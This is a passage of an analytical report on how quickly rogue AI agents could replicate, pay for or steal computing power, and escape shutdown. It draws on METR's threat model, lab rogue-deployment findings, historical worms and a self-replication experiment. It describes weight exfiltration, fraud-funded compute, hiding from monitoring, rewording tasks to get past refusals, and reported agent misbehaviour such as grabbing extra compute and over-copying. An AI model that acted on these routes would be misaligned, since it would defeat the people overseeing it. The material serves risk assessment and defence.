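The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran two exercises in 2025 that began at an earlier stage, when nobody could be sure that control had been lost. IST's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the first, held on 8 April at a Johns Hopkins University symposium in Washington. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. They later learned of signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and a possible Chinese discovery of AGI.

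The participants played American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign actors including China. They had to verify the intelligence, coordinate and choose a proportionate response in real time. They disagreed about priorities and about what the law allowed. One of them, Peter Huang, said afterwards, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He doubted that anyone could write a plan to cover every contingency.

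The conclusions of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) became firmer over time. In May 2025 it wrote that current models of crisis response "may not be equipped" for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats. In its February 2026 report on warning signs, IST wrote that it had run the two exercises to test whether policymakers understood loss of control less well than the laboratories did, and that the exercises had revealed a real gap. By August, after OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had disclosed incidents with real agents, IST had concluded in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) that the exercises of April and June 2025 showed monitoring and response mechanisms lagging well behind what current and near-future models can do.

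The exercises are better evidence for the earlier conclusions than for the last one. People playing officials can discover that they have no plan and don't understand the problem, but they can't measure how long a laboratory's monitoring would take to detect a real model misbehaving. The 2026 incidents are much better evidence of detection time. According to the August article, none of them took place under real-time monitoring.

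The institute set the time pressure in advance, as RAND did in its exercise, but in its own February report it expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If it did emerge gradually and officials still had only a day to decide, the reason would be late detection, and better monitoring would help them more than faster meetings.

### Extremely costly or impossible

Gruetzemacher divides incidents according to whether regaining control would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". In the first case, a government needs plans to contain the AI and then eliminate it. In the second, planning a response is pointless, and the money should go into resilience, which means changing infrastructure and institutions in advance so that such a situation can't arise. The players in Washington decided that regaining control was impossible. The IST scenario appears to assume that control can still be regained,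 since the teams debated containment and proportionate responses.

Within the costly cases, he sorts those in which an AI deliberately resists control by how capable the AI is and how deeply it is embedded in infrastructure:

| | Not yet entrenched | Deeply entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| **Highly capable** | "Self-exfiltration window": the AI has just become independent but still relies on machines that people can identify | A power-seeking AI that anticipates countermeasures and may control money or physical assets |
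| **Less capable** | "Nuisance rogue": it resists shutdown and could do serious harm, but isn't hard to contain | A swarm of modest self-replicating agents on cloud servers and consumer devices |

A fast response matters most in the top left cell. Gruetzemacher assumes that a highly capable AI remains vulnerable for a short time after it becomes independent, whereas the players in Washington thought it was already beyond reach because of a few hidden computers. A delay of a few days would matter much less against a nuisance rogue.

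Money for resilience could be spent on limiting what even a superhuman AI could do. Gruetzemacher suggests hardware that makes autonomous machines refuse commands without cryptographic authorisation, and physical controls that let people quickly shut down energy systems. These measures address the third step of the hidden-copy argument. An AI that could persuade or hack its way into a network still could not command robots or keep the power on. The measures would help even if nobody found the copy, although their designers would have to foresee how an AI might get round them.

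Another is to make a long shutdown bearable, with secure supplies of food and medicines and spare capacity in the power system. Gruetzemacher expects officials to be more willing to order a shutdown if they know that the country can survive it. These preparations would also help officials keep a shutdown in place while they looked for dormant clones. In Gruetzemacher's example of such a clone, an AI splits its weights among many household devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news to decide when to restart the AI, although the restarted AI would run very slowly.

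The surest remedy he can think of is to leave networks and consumer devices disconnected, restore only the power, and eventually replace the equipment. He doubts that any government would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival. A country with good reserves could keep searching for longer before it had to reconnect.

Resilience therefore has some value whether or not the superhuman premise is true. Spending on fast response is riskier, because it helps only if responders can reach a newly independent AI before it has other computers to run on. Gruetzemacher calls that period narrow but doesn't say how many hours or days it would last. Its length would depend largely on how quickly the AI could get suitable chips.

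## How rogue agents would obtain computing power: METR's analysis

An escaped AI with no chips of its own could earn money and rent some. METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI agents can do without human help, has worked on this possibility since 2023. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) describes agents that make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and spend it on computing power to run more copies of themselves, which can also earn money. The paper calls this ability autonomous replication and adaptation.

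An agent can have the ability without being able to steal its own weights, because a developer may already have published them or a thief may have copied them. The developer then gets no alert, and much of the agents' early growth may happen before anyone detects them.

### From escape to a large population

METR developed the idea most fully in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024). In this scenario, a capable model escapes and its copies earn money, which they spend on chips to run more copies. They grow to a very large number and spread out so that the authorities can't shut them all down.

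As a source of income, METR looked at business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals pose by email as an executive or supplier and get a company to pay them. Rogue agents that captured 5 per cent of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agents could set up shell companies to get past the identity checks of firms that sell or rent chips. They could also buy gaming chips from ordinary shops. METR thought these chips made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models. It found no decisive barrier to rogue agents reaching a population equivalent to thousands or even millions of human workers.

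Those estimates of yearly income, chips and numbers don't show how long the agents would take to reach those levels, and the 5 per cent share is an assumption. Criminals do make money on this scale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that North Korea has taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft. But North Korea is a state with trained hackers and a territory where foreign police can't arrest them.

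Copying the weights is the only step whose duration can be calculated from known quantities. For the other steps, the evidence is mostly about whether agents can do them rather than how long they would take. *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues) divides self-replication into obtaining resources, copying the weights out, setting up on new machines and staying there for long periods, and tests each part. Passing these tests would not show how fast a population of agents would grow while people were trying to stop it.

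By 2025, agents could do much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that models could start up rented machines, write software that spreads itself, and copy out their own weights where security was simple. They still failed to get past identity checks and realistic security measures, or to set themselves up to last. The paper also mentions an estimate that replication would require an agent able to complete software tasks that take people weeks. GPT-5 then had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people a little over two hours. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says agents can now finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress is easy to check. They do much worse at work that requires stealth or anticipating what an opponent will do, as hiding from the police would.

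### Why dispersed agents would be hard to shut down

After consulting outside experts, METR concluded that rogue agents could probably hide most of a network of "stealth compute clusters" from the authorities if they competently used known methods of staying anonymous. These clusters would be small groups of machines in different places, so that finding one would not lead investigators to the rest.

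A machine may keep running for a while after investigators find it. In *Linkpost for Jan Leike on Self Exfiltration*, Leike, an AI safety researcher, points out that the developer of an escaped model would have to contact the machines' owners, who may not answer or may refuse to help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that copies spread across many owners' machines have no single off switch. Responders would have to deal with the owners one by one, which could take weeks or months.

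*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post from May 2024, makes the strongest claim of this kind. It argues that once a capable enough model is public, it is probably too late to stop the agents. Volunteers would share the weights, anybody could restart a copy that the authorities had deleted, and a copy could lie dormant on a home computer. On this view, there is no response window because the agents are entrenched from the moment of release. The post limits the claim to models that can adapt well enough to avoid detection, and accepts that people could probably stop early, clumsier versions if these caused enough trouble.

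Nobody can delete every copy of a published file, but responders might still keep the number of running agents small, because each agent needs chips for as long as it runs.

METR decided not to make rogue replication a priority, although it continued to test for adaptation, self-sufficiency and stealth, which matter in many other kinds of AI risk. Participants in the discussion that followed the May 2024 post gave further reasons to rank the threat lower. They argued that agents of roughly human ability would live on the fringes of society, constantly evading shutdown, and would have to keep pace with the leading laboratories on far fewer chips. Spending large sums would attract the police. People would also be deliberately deploying millions of other AIs, some of them in very sensitive jobs. One participant added that researchers had first proposed autonomous replication as a convenient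 measure of ability, and that others had come to treat it as a prediction.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed that the threat was not very compelling on its own. He worried more that if governments tried to slow AI development, rogue agents could carry on regardless. He estimated that this would make a slowdown perhaps 20 per cent less likely to work. His concern is a reason to care about rogue agents that survive for years, but it doesn't require anyone to stop them within hours.

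### A growth sum

A simple calculation gives some idea of how fast agents could grow if they paid for their chips. Suppose that every dollar they spend on rented chips brings back $1.50 a week later, and that they reinvest all of it. The fleet then grows by half each week and doubles in about 12 days. In general,

*doubling time = payment delay × ln 2 ÷ ln (return per dollar)*

where ln is the natural logarithm. Changing the two assumptions gives these doubling times:

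| Return on each dollar | Paid after a day | Paid after a week | Paid after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| **$1.10** | 7 days | 51 days | 218 days |
| **$1.50** | 1.7 days | 12 days | 51 days |
| **$2.00** | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days |

The delay before an agent can spend its earnings matters as much as the profit. Fraudsters have to wait for payments to clear and then launder them, and a freelancer's client may take a month to pay. Cryptocurrency could shorten the wait. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) treats access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, partly because it is a step towards acquiring computing power.

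Ten doublings turn one copy into about a thousand. If each dollar spent brings in $1.50, that takes 17 days when the money arrives after a day, four months when it arrives after a week, and nearly a year and a half when it arrives after 30 days. For the fleet to double every hour, the $1.50 would have to arrive within about 35 minutes.

Responders to a fleet of this kind would lose little by taking a few days to act. In the 12-day case, the fleet would grow by 19 per cent while a government spent three days on attribution. After a month's delay, it would be nearly six times its original size.

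Providers would not have to find every machine to stop the growth, either. If they closed a third of the agents' accounts each week, before the chips had earned anything, a return of $1.50 per dollar spent would shrink to $1.00 and the fleet would stay the same size. The May 2024 post uses a similar break-even test: if a chip costs $1 an hour, can an agent continuously earn $1 an hour? The post suggests that this would start something like exponential growth, but an agent that earns exactly its rent has no money left to rent more chips.

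There is very little evidence that agents can earn an income. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000, four days and internet access, with instructions to make as much money as possible. It made nothing in four runs. Four days is too short for work that pays after a week, and later models may do better. Still, the only measured income is zero, and a fleet that earned nothing could not keep running after its initial money ran out.

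### Could anyone cut off paid-for chips?

In the discussion of the May 2024 post, one participant thought that the authorities would struggle to stop agents from committing crimes but could fairly easily stop them from paying for computing power. Greenblatt doubted the second claim. He argued that someone would have to control the sale and rental of ordinary servers with eight H100 chips, which many customers want for legitimate reasons.

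The size of the model helps the authorities. Greenblatt guessed that the compressed weights of a leading model might take up 5 terabytes, too much for one such server but within the capacity of 8 to 12. A second calculation split a 10-terabyte model across 20 servers, each holding some of the model's layers and passing its result to the next. Each server would send only about 32 kilobytes per token, so an ordinary data-centre connection of 1 gigabyte per second could carry about 30,000 tokens per second. The participant who made this calculation halved that figure to be realistic and judged that the arrangement would probably work, though this was not obvious.

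A throughput of 15,000 tokens per second would support about 300 agents running at 50 tokens per second each. If a chip costs $1 an hour, the 20 servers would cost about $27,000 a week, or $90 per agent. To return $1.50 for every dollar spent on computing, each agent would have to earn about $134 a week. A competent worker could easily earn that, although Opus 4.7 would not have.

The same figures also imply a limit on growth. If email fraud brings in at most $200 million a year, it would pay for about 23,000 chips, or about 0.15 per cent of the world's AI chips as of January 2026. That is enough to run about 43,000 agents. Agents that started with 20 servers and doubled that number every 12 days would reach the limit in about 12 weeks, and would then need another source of income to keep growing.

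Agents could hide better by using small groups of machines far apart, but a large model runs badly when the connections between its parts are slow. Gaming chips are an awkward substitute because a top gaming card in 2024 had only 24 gigabytes of memory, so 5 terabytes of weights would fill more than 200 of them. An agent based on a smaller model would be easier to run, but it would presumably be worse at fraud and hiding.

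Identity checks may be less of an obstacle than they sound. One participant in the 2024 discussion had rented three eight-chip servers the week before without any check. Three or four such rentals would have been enough for Greenblatt's 5-terabyte model. Where a provider does check, agents could recruit people to buy chips in shops, have chips delivered through intermediaries, or set up a fake AI start-up. They could then house the chips in an office building or with a hosting company that asked few questions. Nobody has timed an agent doing any of this, but deliveries and company registrations usually take days or weeks.

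The two sides disagree partly because they had different scales in mind. The participant who described the fake start-ups was defending the claim that rogue agents would be difficult to eliminate completely, and compared them to insurgents and hacker networks. He did not claim that they could obtain 5 per cent of the world's chips, and he expected their position to get worse as sellers took more care. The sceptic was thinking of agents that spend millions of dollars and behave like a large criminal organisation, which the police have many ways to notice. A few hundred agents might therefore hold out for years, but a population big enough to be dangerous would take months to build and would be more visible throughout.

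It is less certain that anyone would try to stop them. Another participant knew of no country that outlaws autonomous AIs that otherwise obey the law, and estimated only about a 60 per cent chance that humanity would hunt down all such agents. A computing provider has no obvious reason to investigate a customer who pays on time.

### Stolen computing power

An agent that steals computing power does not have to pay rent, wait for payment or pass an identity check. Its growth then depends on how often its copies can break into other suitable machines. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, describes an experiment in which an agent found a weakness in about 80 per cent of cases, exploited it in 53 per cent of those, and then copied itself in 88 per cent of the cases where the exploit worked. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 37 per cent. The 88 per cent figure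 partly reflects tools that the researchers had prepared for the copying.

If each copy attacks one new machine a day and succeeds 37 per cent of the time, the number of copies doubles in 2.2 days. With one attack an hour, it doubles in 2.2 hours. These attack rates are invented, but they show how a response window could be only hours long. Agents could multiply within a working day by stealing computing power, but not by paying for it on any plausible terms.

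The calculation leaves out two things that would slow the theft. First, owners would clean infected machines, and if each copy makes one attack per day, growth stops when they clean about 27 per cent of those machines each day. Second, an agent running on a leading model would need to control 8 to 20 well-connected servers at once. Such servers are expensive, and owners who planned to use them for other work would soon notice that they were busy. Very fast theft is therefore more plausible for agents running on small models than for those running on the most capable ones.

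An agent could also steal access to a model instead of stealing chips. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (passwords that let a program use a developer's model) in March 2026 and used up a substantial amount of credit. The attackers were outsiders, not METR's own test agents, but an agent could do the same. It would get computing power immediately but lose it as soon as someone cancelled the key.

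### Agents inside the developer's own data centres

The largest supply of chips that an agent could reach may belong to the company that developed it. AI companies use their newest models internally, often before announcing them, and many employees give agents all the permissions they have themselves. METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined what such agents could get away with.

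The report covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used them. METR ran six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, reviewed incidents in which agents misbehaved, and looked at the companies' monitoring. One METR researcher, David Rein, spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile Claude.

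METR's analysis centers on rogue deployments, which are sets of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents at all four companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal one. They could take roughly as much computing power as the employee they worked for could use, set up machines to run more agents, and hide this from casual oversight. 80,000 Hours reports that Rein thought an agent at Anthropic could get enough computing power to run about one copy of a leading model.

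Agents sought more computing power for a fairly mundane reason. Training rewards them for appearing to finish difficult tasks, and more computing power helps them do that. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use a particular model, found that the account had run out of credit, and searched online for a free model instead. METR knew of no agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

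METR also found that agents could not hide a rogue deployment of significant size from an active investigation by the company, or make one that would withstand a high-priority effort to shut it down. To persist, an agent would have to keep its passwords working, start backup copies and communicate with them without leaving unusual entries in billing records and network logs. A single mistake could expose it, and agents made mistakes often. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance when METR asked them to distinguish 16 effective strategies for evading the company's monitoring from 16 ineffective ones.

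Rein estimated that a hostile Claude trying to do anything substantial would be caught within a few days, or weeks at most. Anthropic could have longer than that to respond, because the agents would be running on machines that the company can switch off, and most of the damage they had done by then could be found and reversed. A developer in this position could therefore detect the problem late and still stop the agents.

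Rein's range is one expert's judgement about one company, and it depends on someone looking. OpenAI took eight days to notice the July intrusion, which falls within that range, but OpenAI is a different company and its agents had already reached outside systems.

Agents that copied the weights out would escape this arrangement, and companies differ in how well they guard against it. According to 80,000 Hours, two people must approve access to the weights at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind planned a similar rule, and Meta, xAI and DeepSeek had no publicly known one in May. Under such a rule, an agent would have to deceive or persuade a second person before it could copy the weights out, which might give the developer another chance to notice.

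### Later statements from METR

METR wrote that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", and it plans to repeat the assessment about every six months. By September, a US Senate subcommittee had held a hearing on rogue AI and attacks by AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) stressed that policymakers need reliable information about what people have observed from AI systems.

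Ajeya Cotra, who led the Frontier Risk Report with Hjalmar Wijk, had become much more worried by then. In late August, after helping to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, she wrote in a personal capacity that leading agents would probably be able to set up a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. Her forecast covers only that first step. She thinks a takeover could follow if the agents disabled the systems for detecting them and brought newer, more capable models into the group, while the company handed over more and more of its work.

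Agents in this position would not have to earn or steal anything, because they would use some of the chips the company kept buying. Their growth could take many months, and a fast shutdown would still work as long as people controlled the machines and knew that something was wrong. OpenAI's half-hour deadlines would help little against them, because the half hour starts with an alert from monitoring tools that the agents would have disabled.

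## How fast self-copying software spreads: computer worms and AI agents

Rogue agents that stay inside their developer's data centres could take months to grow. Computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine without human help, have spread across the internet in minutes. They are the strongest precedent for an incident in which no one has time to respond.

### Code Red and Slammer

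Code Red got into computers through a flaw in Microsoft's web server software. Its first version spread slowly because every copy tried the same addresses in the same order. A corrected version appeared at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that it had infected more than 359,000 computers by midnight, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight only because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website.

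Slammer was far faster. It began to spread just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute. Within ten minutes the worm had infected more than 90 per cent of vulnerable machines, and it infected at least 75,000 in all.

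Slammer spread quickly because the whole worm was only 376 bytes, which fitted into a single packet of data, and the sending machine didn't have to wait for a reply. Code Red was about ten times as large and had to open a connection to each address before it could send a copy. Slammer could send copies as fast as each machine's internet connection allowed, and after three minutes it slowed down mainly because it had clogged the networks. It carried no destructive code, but the congestion did harm. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues, 2003) mentions failures in Bank of America's cash machines and in the data-entry terminals of an emergency call service in Washington state.

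Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against worms this fast have to be automatic. They also pointed out that a quieter worm could have stopped sending after ten minutes and lain dormant. Investigators would then have needed hours or days just to identify the attack and might never have found many of the infected machines, which is the closest the history of worms comes to entrenchment within minutes.

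Blocking Slammer also caused unusually little disruption, because its traffic was easy to recognise and used a channel that few important services needed. If the worm had used the channel for ordinary web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm itself. Some internet providers temporarily blocked web traffic to contain Code Red.

### The Warhol worm

Five months before Slammer, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, had argued that worms could outrun any human response. They started from a simple model of Code Red:

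*da/dt = K a (1 − a)*

Here *a* is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and *K* is the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at the start. Growth is exponential at first and then slows as the worm runs out of machines to infect.

The model fitted Code Red's spread reasonably well with *K* at 1.8. That implies a doubling time of about 23 minutes, although the Slammer paper gives 37 minutes for Code Red. The shorter figure fits the timing better. At 1.8 new victims an hour, a worm that starts on one machine needs about seven hours to infect half of 359,000, and the fitted curve reaches its halfway point about seven hours after the outbreak began. (Slammer's estimated rate of seven victims a minute would likewise mean doubling in about six seconds rather than 8.5.)

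Infecting the first few thousand machines took most of those seven hours. Staniford and colleagues suggested that a worm's author could skip this stage by preparing a list of 10,000 to 50,000 likely victims in advance. If Code Red had started with 10,000 machines, it would have reached the halfway point in about two hours. They calculated that a worm that used such a list and also stopped its copies from searching the same addresses could infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to perhaps an hour. They called this a Warhol worm, after Andy Warhol's fifteen minutes of fame. A worm with a list covering the whole internet might need only tens of seconds.

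Slammer used neither technique and still finished spreading within the time that "How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time" had given for a Warhol worm, so the paper's basic claim about speed was right. The paper treated slow worms as an equally serious threat. It estimated that a worm hiding its copies in normal traffic could take over more than ten million machines without anyone noticing. Responders might then have weeks to stop the worm but lose all of them because they hadn't detected it.

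### Infected machines that nobody cleaned

A worm that spreads quickly can still be easy to remove. Restarting a computer cleared Code Red, though the worm could return immediately if the owner had not installed Microsoft's patch. That patch had been available for over three weeks before the main outbreak, and the patch for Slammer for about six months before that worm spread.

Owners were slow to install the patches. Moore and colleagues checked a random sample of Code Red's victims every day after the outbreak and found that the number of patched machines rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day in late July, despite heavy news coverage. When the worm became active again on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 addresses in a day. The patched share climbed from 32 to 64 per cent only after that. Code Red lasted because hundreds of thousands of people each had to apply a simple fix, and many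 didn't know they were running a web server.

An AI agent that had spread across many owners' computers would pose the same problem. It might also be able to change its method of attack, so a single patch or blocking rule would be less likely to stop it.

### How responders stopped WannaCry and held back Conficker

WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, began to spread at about 08:00 UTC on 12 May 2017. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, was on holiday and had gone out to lunch. According to his *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), he got home about five and a half hours into the outbreak, obtained a copy of the worm, ran it on a test machine and saw that it tried to contact an unregistered web domain. He registered the domain at once, as he had done with thousands of others to track malicious software. WannaCry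 shut itself down whenever that domain answered, so his registration stopped it from encrypting any more computers.

Hutchins did not know this for several hours. Early that evening an employee examined the code and told him that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again with the domain reachable and then unreachable, and confirmed that registering it had prevented the encryption. The response had worked before anyone understood it, and without anyone knowing who was behind the attack.

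It was also lucky. Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt by the worm's creators to detect researchers' test machines, and he warned that they could remove it. Three days later Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a new version that used a different domain, which Check Point had registered. In 2017 Hutchins believed he had stopped both the worm's spread and its encryption. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) corrects this and reports that the worm is still spreading, without its ransomware, and has reached an estimated 3 to 16 million computers.

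Conficker, which appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows computers, took much longer to deal with. Every day each infected machine generated a list of 250 domains and tried to contact them for instructions, so the worm's author needed to register only a few to control the machines. Security researchers worked out the lists and began registering the domains first.

*Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how slowly the response to the worm was organized. A security firm called Support Intelligence paid for many of the domain registrations until it asked for help in late January 2009. The main participants met on 3 February, more than ten weeks after the worm's release. Later that month a new version appeared that would generate 50,000 domains a day from 1 April, spread over more than 100 top-level domains, including country domains. The group now needed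 help from registries worldwide. Some refused to act without a court order, and even a one-day delay can be too long when the list of domains changes daily.

The Conficker Working Group was a voluntary collaboration of companies, researchers and registries, with no official sponsor. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports that members thought their biggest success was keeping the worm's author from controlling the infected machines. They thought their biggest failure was being unable to clean those machines. About seven million were still infected in October 2009, though the author could do little with them.

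In both cases, responders exploited the worm's dependence on something outside the infected machine. WannaCry encrypted files only if a particular domain failed to answer, and Conficker got its instructions from a set of domains. Conficker's author later let infected machines pass files directly to one another, which made the domains less important. An AI agent's most important outside dependency is the model.

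### Agents that call a company's model

Many agents are fairly small programs that send requests to a model on a company's computers. Copying such an agent to another machine means copying the program, its instructions and a password for the model, which takes seconds once the agent has access to the machine. Because the model itself doesn't have to be copied, nearly any computer can run the agent without special chips.

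But the company can stop all the copies that share a password by cancelling it, without knowing where they are. This takes minutes once someone has recognised the agent. Recognising it is harder if the copies use many stolen accounts, because their requests then look like those of separate customers. Even so, all the requests pass through the company's systems, where staff can search for a common pattern.

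An agent could avoid relying on the company by running a model on a machine it controls and having its copies call that model. The copies could then spread among ordinary computers, but they would have to share one model's capacity, and they would all stop if responders found that machine and switched it off.

Only an agent that takes its weights along has no such weak point.

### The self-replication experiment of May 2026

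The fullest test of that is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by the research group Palisade. In each of over 1,000 trials, an agent had to break into another machine, copy a model and its supporting software there, and get the new copy to answer requests. Several of Alibaba's openly available Qwen models copied their own weights. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models could not copy theirs, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

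| Model running the agent | Weights copied | Working copies, excluding refusals | Working copies, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| **GPT-5.4** | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | Its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| **Qwen3.5-122B** | Its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| **Qwen3.6-35B** | Its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
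| **Qwen3.5-35B** | Its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0 of 26 (0%) |

Success rates had risen quickly. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, succeeded 6 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 never succeeded. Refusals made a large difference to some models' rates, but models refused inconsistently, and the researchers could get round refusals by describing the task differently. Anyone with the weights of an open model can also train it not to refuse.

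The runs led by Claude combine the two kinds of agent. Anthropic could have cut off the Claude agent at any moment, but that would not have stopped the Qwen copy Claude had already installed. That copy would be a weaker attacker, though. Claude's 81 per cent figure applies only to copies that Claude makes, and every later generation would rely on Qwen's abilities.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. In the longest demonstration, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, then to Finland, then to India, exploiting a different weakness each time. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each. No one intervened until the researchers ended the experiment, at which point the last copy was ready to continue.

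They had made the targets easy, however:

- Each target ran a web application that the researchers had written with a single, simple weakness.
- The application stored login details for the machine itself, which real ones rarely do.
- Nothing on the target tried to detect or block the attack.
- The agent knew the target's name and didn't have to search for one.
- Every target had chips that could run the model.

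Most of the runs also copied the files between two isolated environments on a single server, not over the internet. The three-continent chain is the exception, so it is better evidence of how long spreading takes.

Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the first target in 64 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19 per cent. The researchers attributed most of the later failures to timeouts and to agents running out of working memory, which better software might fix. When they tested the chain hop by hop, the success rate also fell, to 9 per cent for the second target and 6 per cent for the third.

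These rates can replace the invented ones in the earlier calculation about stolen chips. If each copy makes one attempt an hour and always has more targets as easy as these, a 33 per cent success rate doubles the number of copies every 2.4 hours, and one copy becomes about 940 in a day. At 19 per cent, the number doubles every four hours and reaches about 65 in a day. At 6 per cent, it reaches about four. A fairly small change in the success rate can therefore greatly change how many infected machines responders face the next morning.

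The researchers compare the 30 to 60 minutes with the ten days that organisations typically take to detect an intrusion, according to the security company Mandiant. They expect copies to appear faster than people can find and remove them. Detection could well be that slow, but the researchers also say that the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable chips, which they didn't test.

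### What other replication tests measured

Other tests cover parts of the process. In RepliBench, the UK AI Security Institute's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of solving a task within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The institute never asked an agent to do all the tasks in a row, so the results don't show how long a copy takes. In another 2025 study, Qwen2.5-32B copied itself in 70 per cent of trials, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine.

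Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* whether agents make more copies of themselves than they need. They put 21 models in charge of a service running on a cluster, a group of machines that a single program manages. In one task the service became overloaded, and the agent could start more copies of itself to share the work. Over half the models tended to start too many. Qwen2.5-72B did so in all ten trials, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved the problem every time without starting more than it needed.

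Copying was easy in this test because the agents had permission to use the cluster and could start a copy with one command. The copies could multiply very quickly, but only on the machines assigned to the cluster, and its operator could delete them just as easily. The test is evidence that an agent may copy itself too much without any hostile aim, but it is not evidence of how fast agents could break into other people's computers.

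To spread, an agent must also try to copy itself. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by the end of 2025, although success rates on its tests had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years.

### How long the weights take to copy

An agent that takes its weights along has far more to move than a worm does. The minimum time is simple to work out:

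*transfer time = size of the file in bits ÷ speed of the connection in bits per second*

Greenblatt guesses that the compressed weights of a leading model take up five terabytes, or 40 trillion bits. Copying them takes about 67 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 11 hours at 1 gigabit per second. The table compares these times with those for smaller files, assuming two bytes per parameter for the 27-billion-parameter model. Slammer's size of 404 bytes includes the addressing data it needed to travel.

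| What has to move | Size | At 100 megabits/s | At 1 gigabit/s | At 10 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slammer** | 404 bytes | 32 microseconds | 3 microseconds | 0.3 microseconds |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7 minutes | 43 seconds |
| **Qwen3.5-122B** | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes | 95 seconds |
| **Leading model (assumed)** | 5 TB | 4.6 days | 11 hours | 67 minutes |

The Slammer worm spread across the internet in ten minutes. In that time, a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send only 15 per cent of the leading AI model to a single destination.

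These are the fastest possible times, because they assume that the agent has the whole connection to itself from end to end and leave out the time needed to break in, install software and start the model. If each copy of the leading model could send itself to one new place at a time over a 10-gigabit connection, ten doublings would take about 11 hours and produce roughly a thousand copies. At 1 gigabit, they would take more than four and a half days. An agent could speed this up by collecting different parts of the file from several copies at once.

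Chips would probably run out first. If one copy needs 8 to 20 servers with eight chips each, a thousand copies need 64,000 to 160,000 chips, or up to about 1 per cent of the world's AI chips as of January 2026. The agents would have to take over these chips in groups with fast connections between them, within half a day and without the owners noticing. The 11-hour figure means only that bandwidth does not rule out rapid growth.

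Network speed hardly limits how fast small models can spread. Copying Qwen3.6-27B's weights over a 1-gigabit connection would take about seven minutes, yet each hop in the three-continent chain took 54 minutes. The machines' connection speeds are unknown, but the agent probably spent much of that time breaking in and getting the software to run. Those steps could become faster as models improve. An agent based on an openly available model can also download the weights from a public site instead of copying them from its current machine, as some of the Palisade agents did.

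Small models are also becoming better attackers. Qwen3.6-35B gained full control of its target in 81 per cent of runs, compared with 36 per cent for its predecessor of the same size.

### Networks that someone defends

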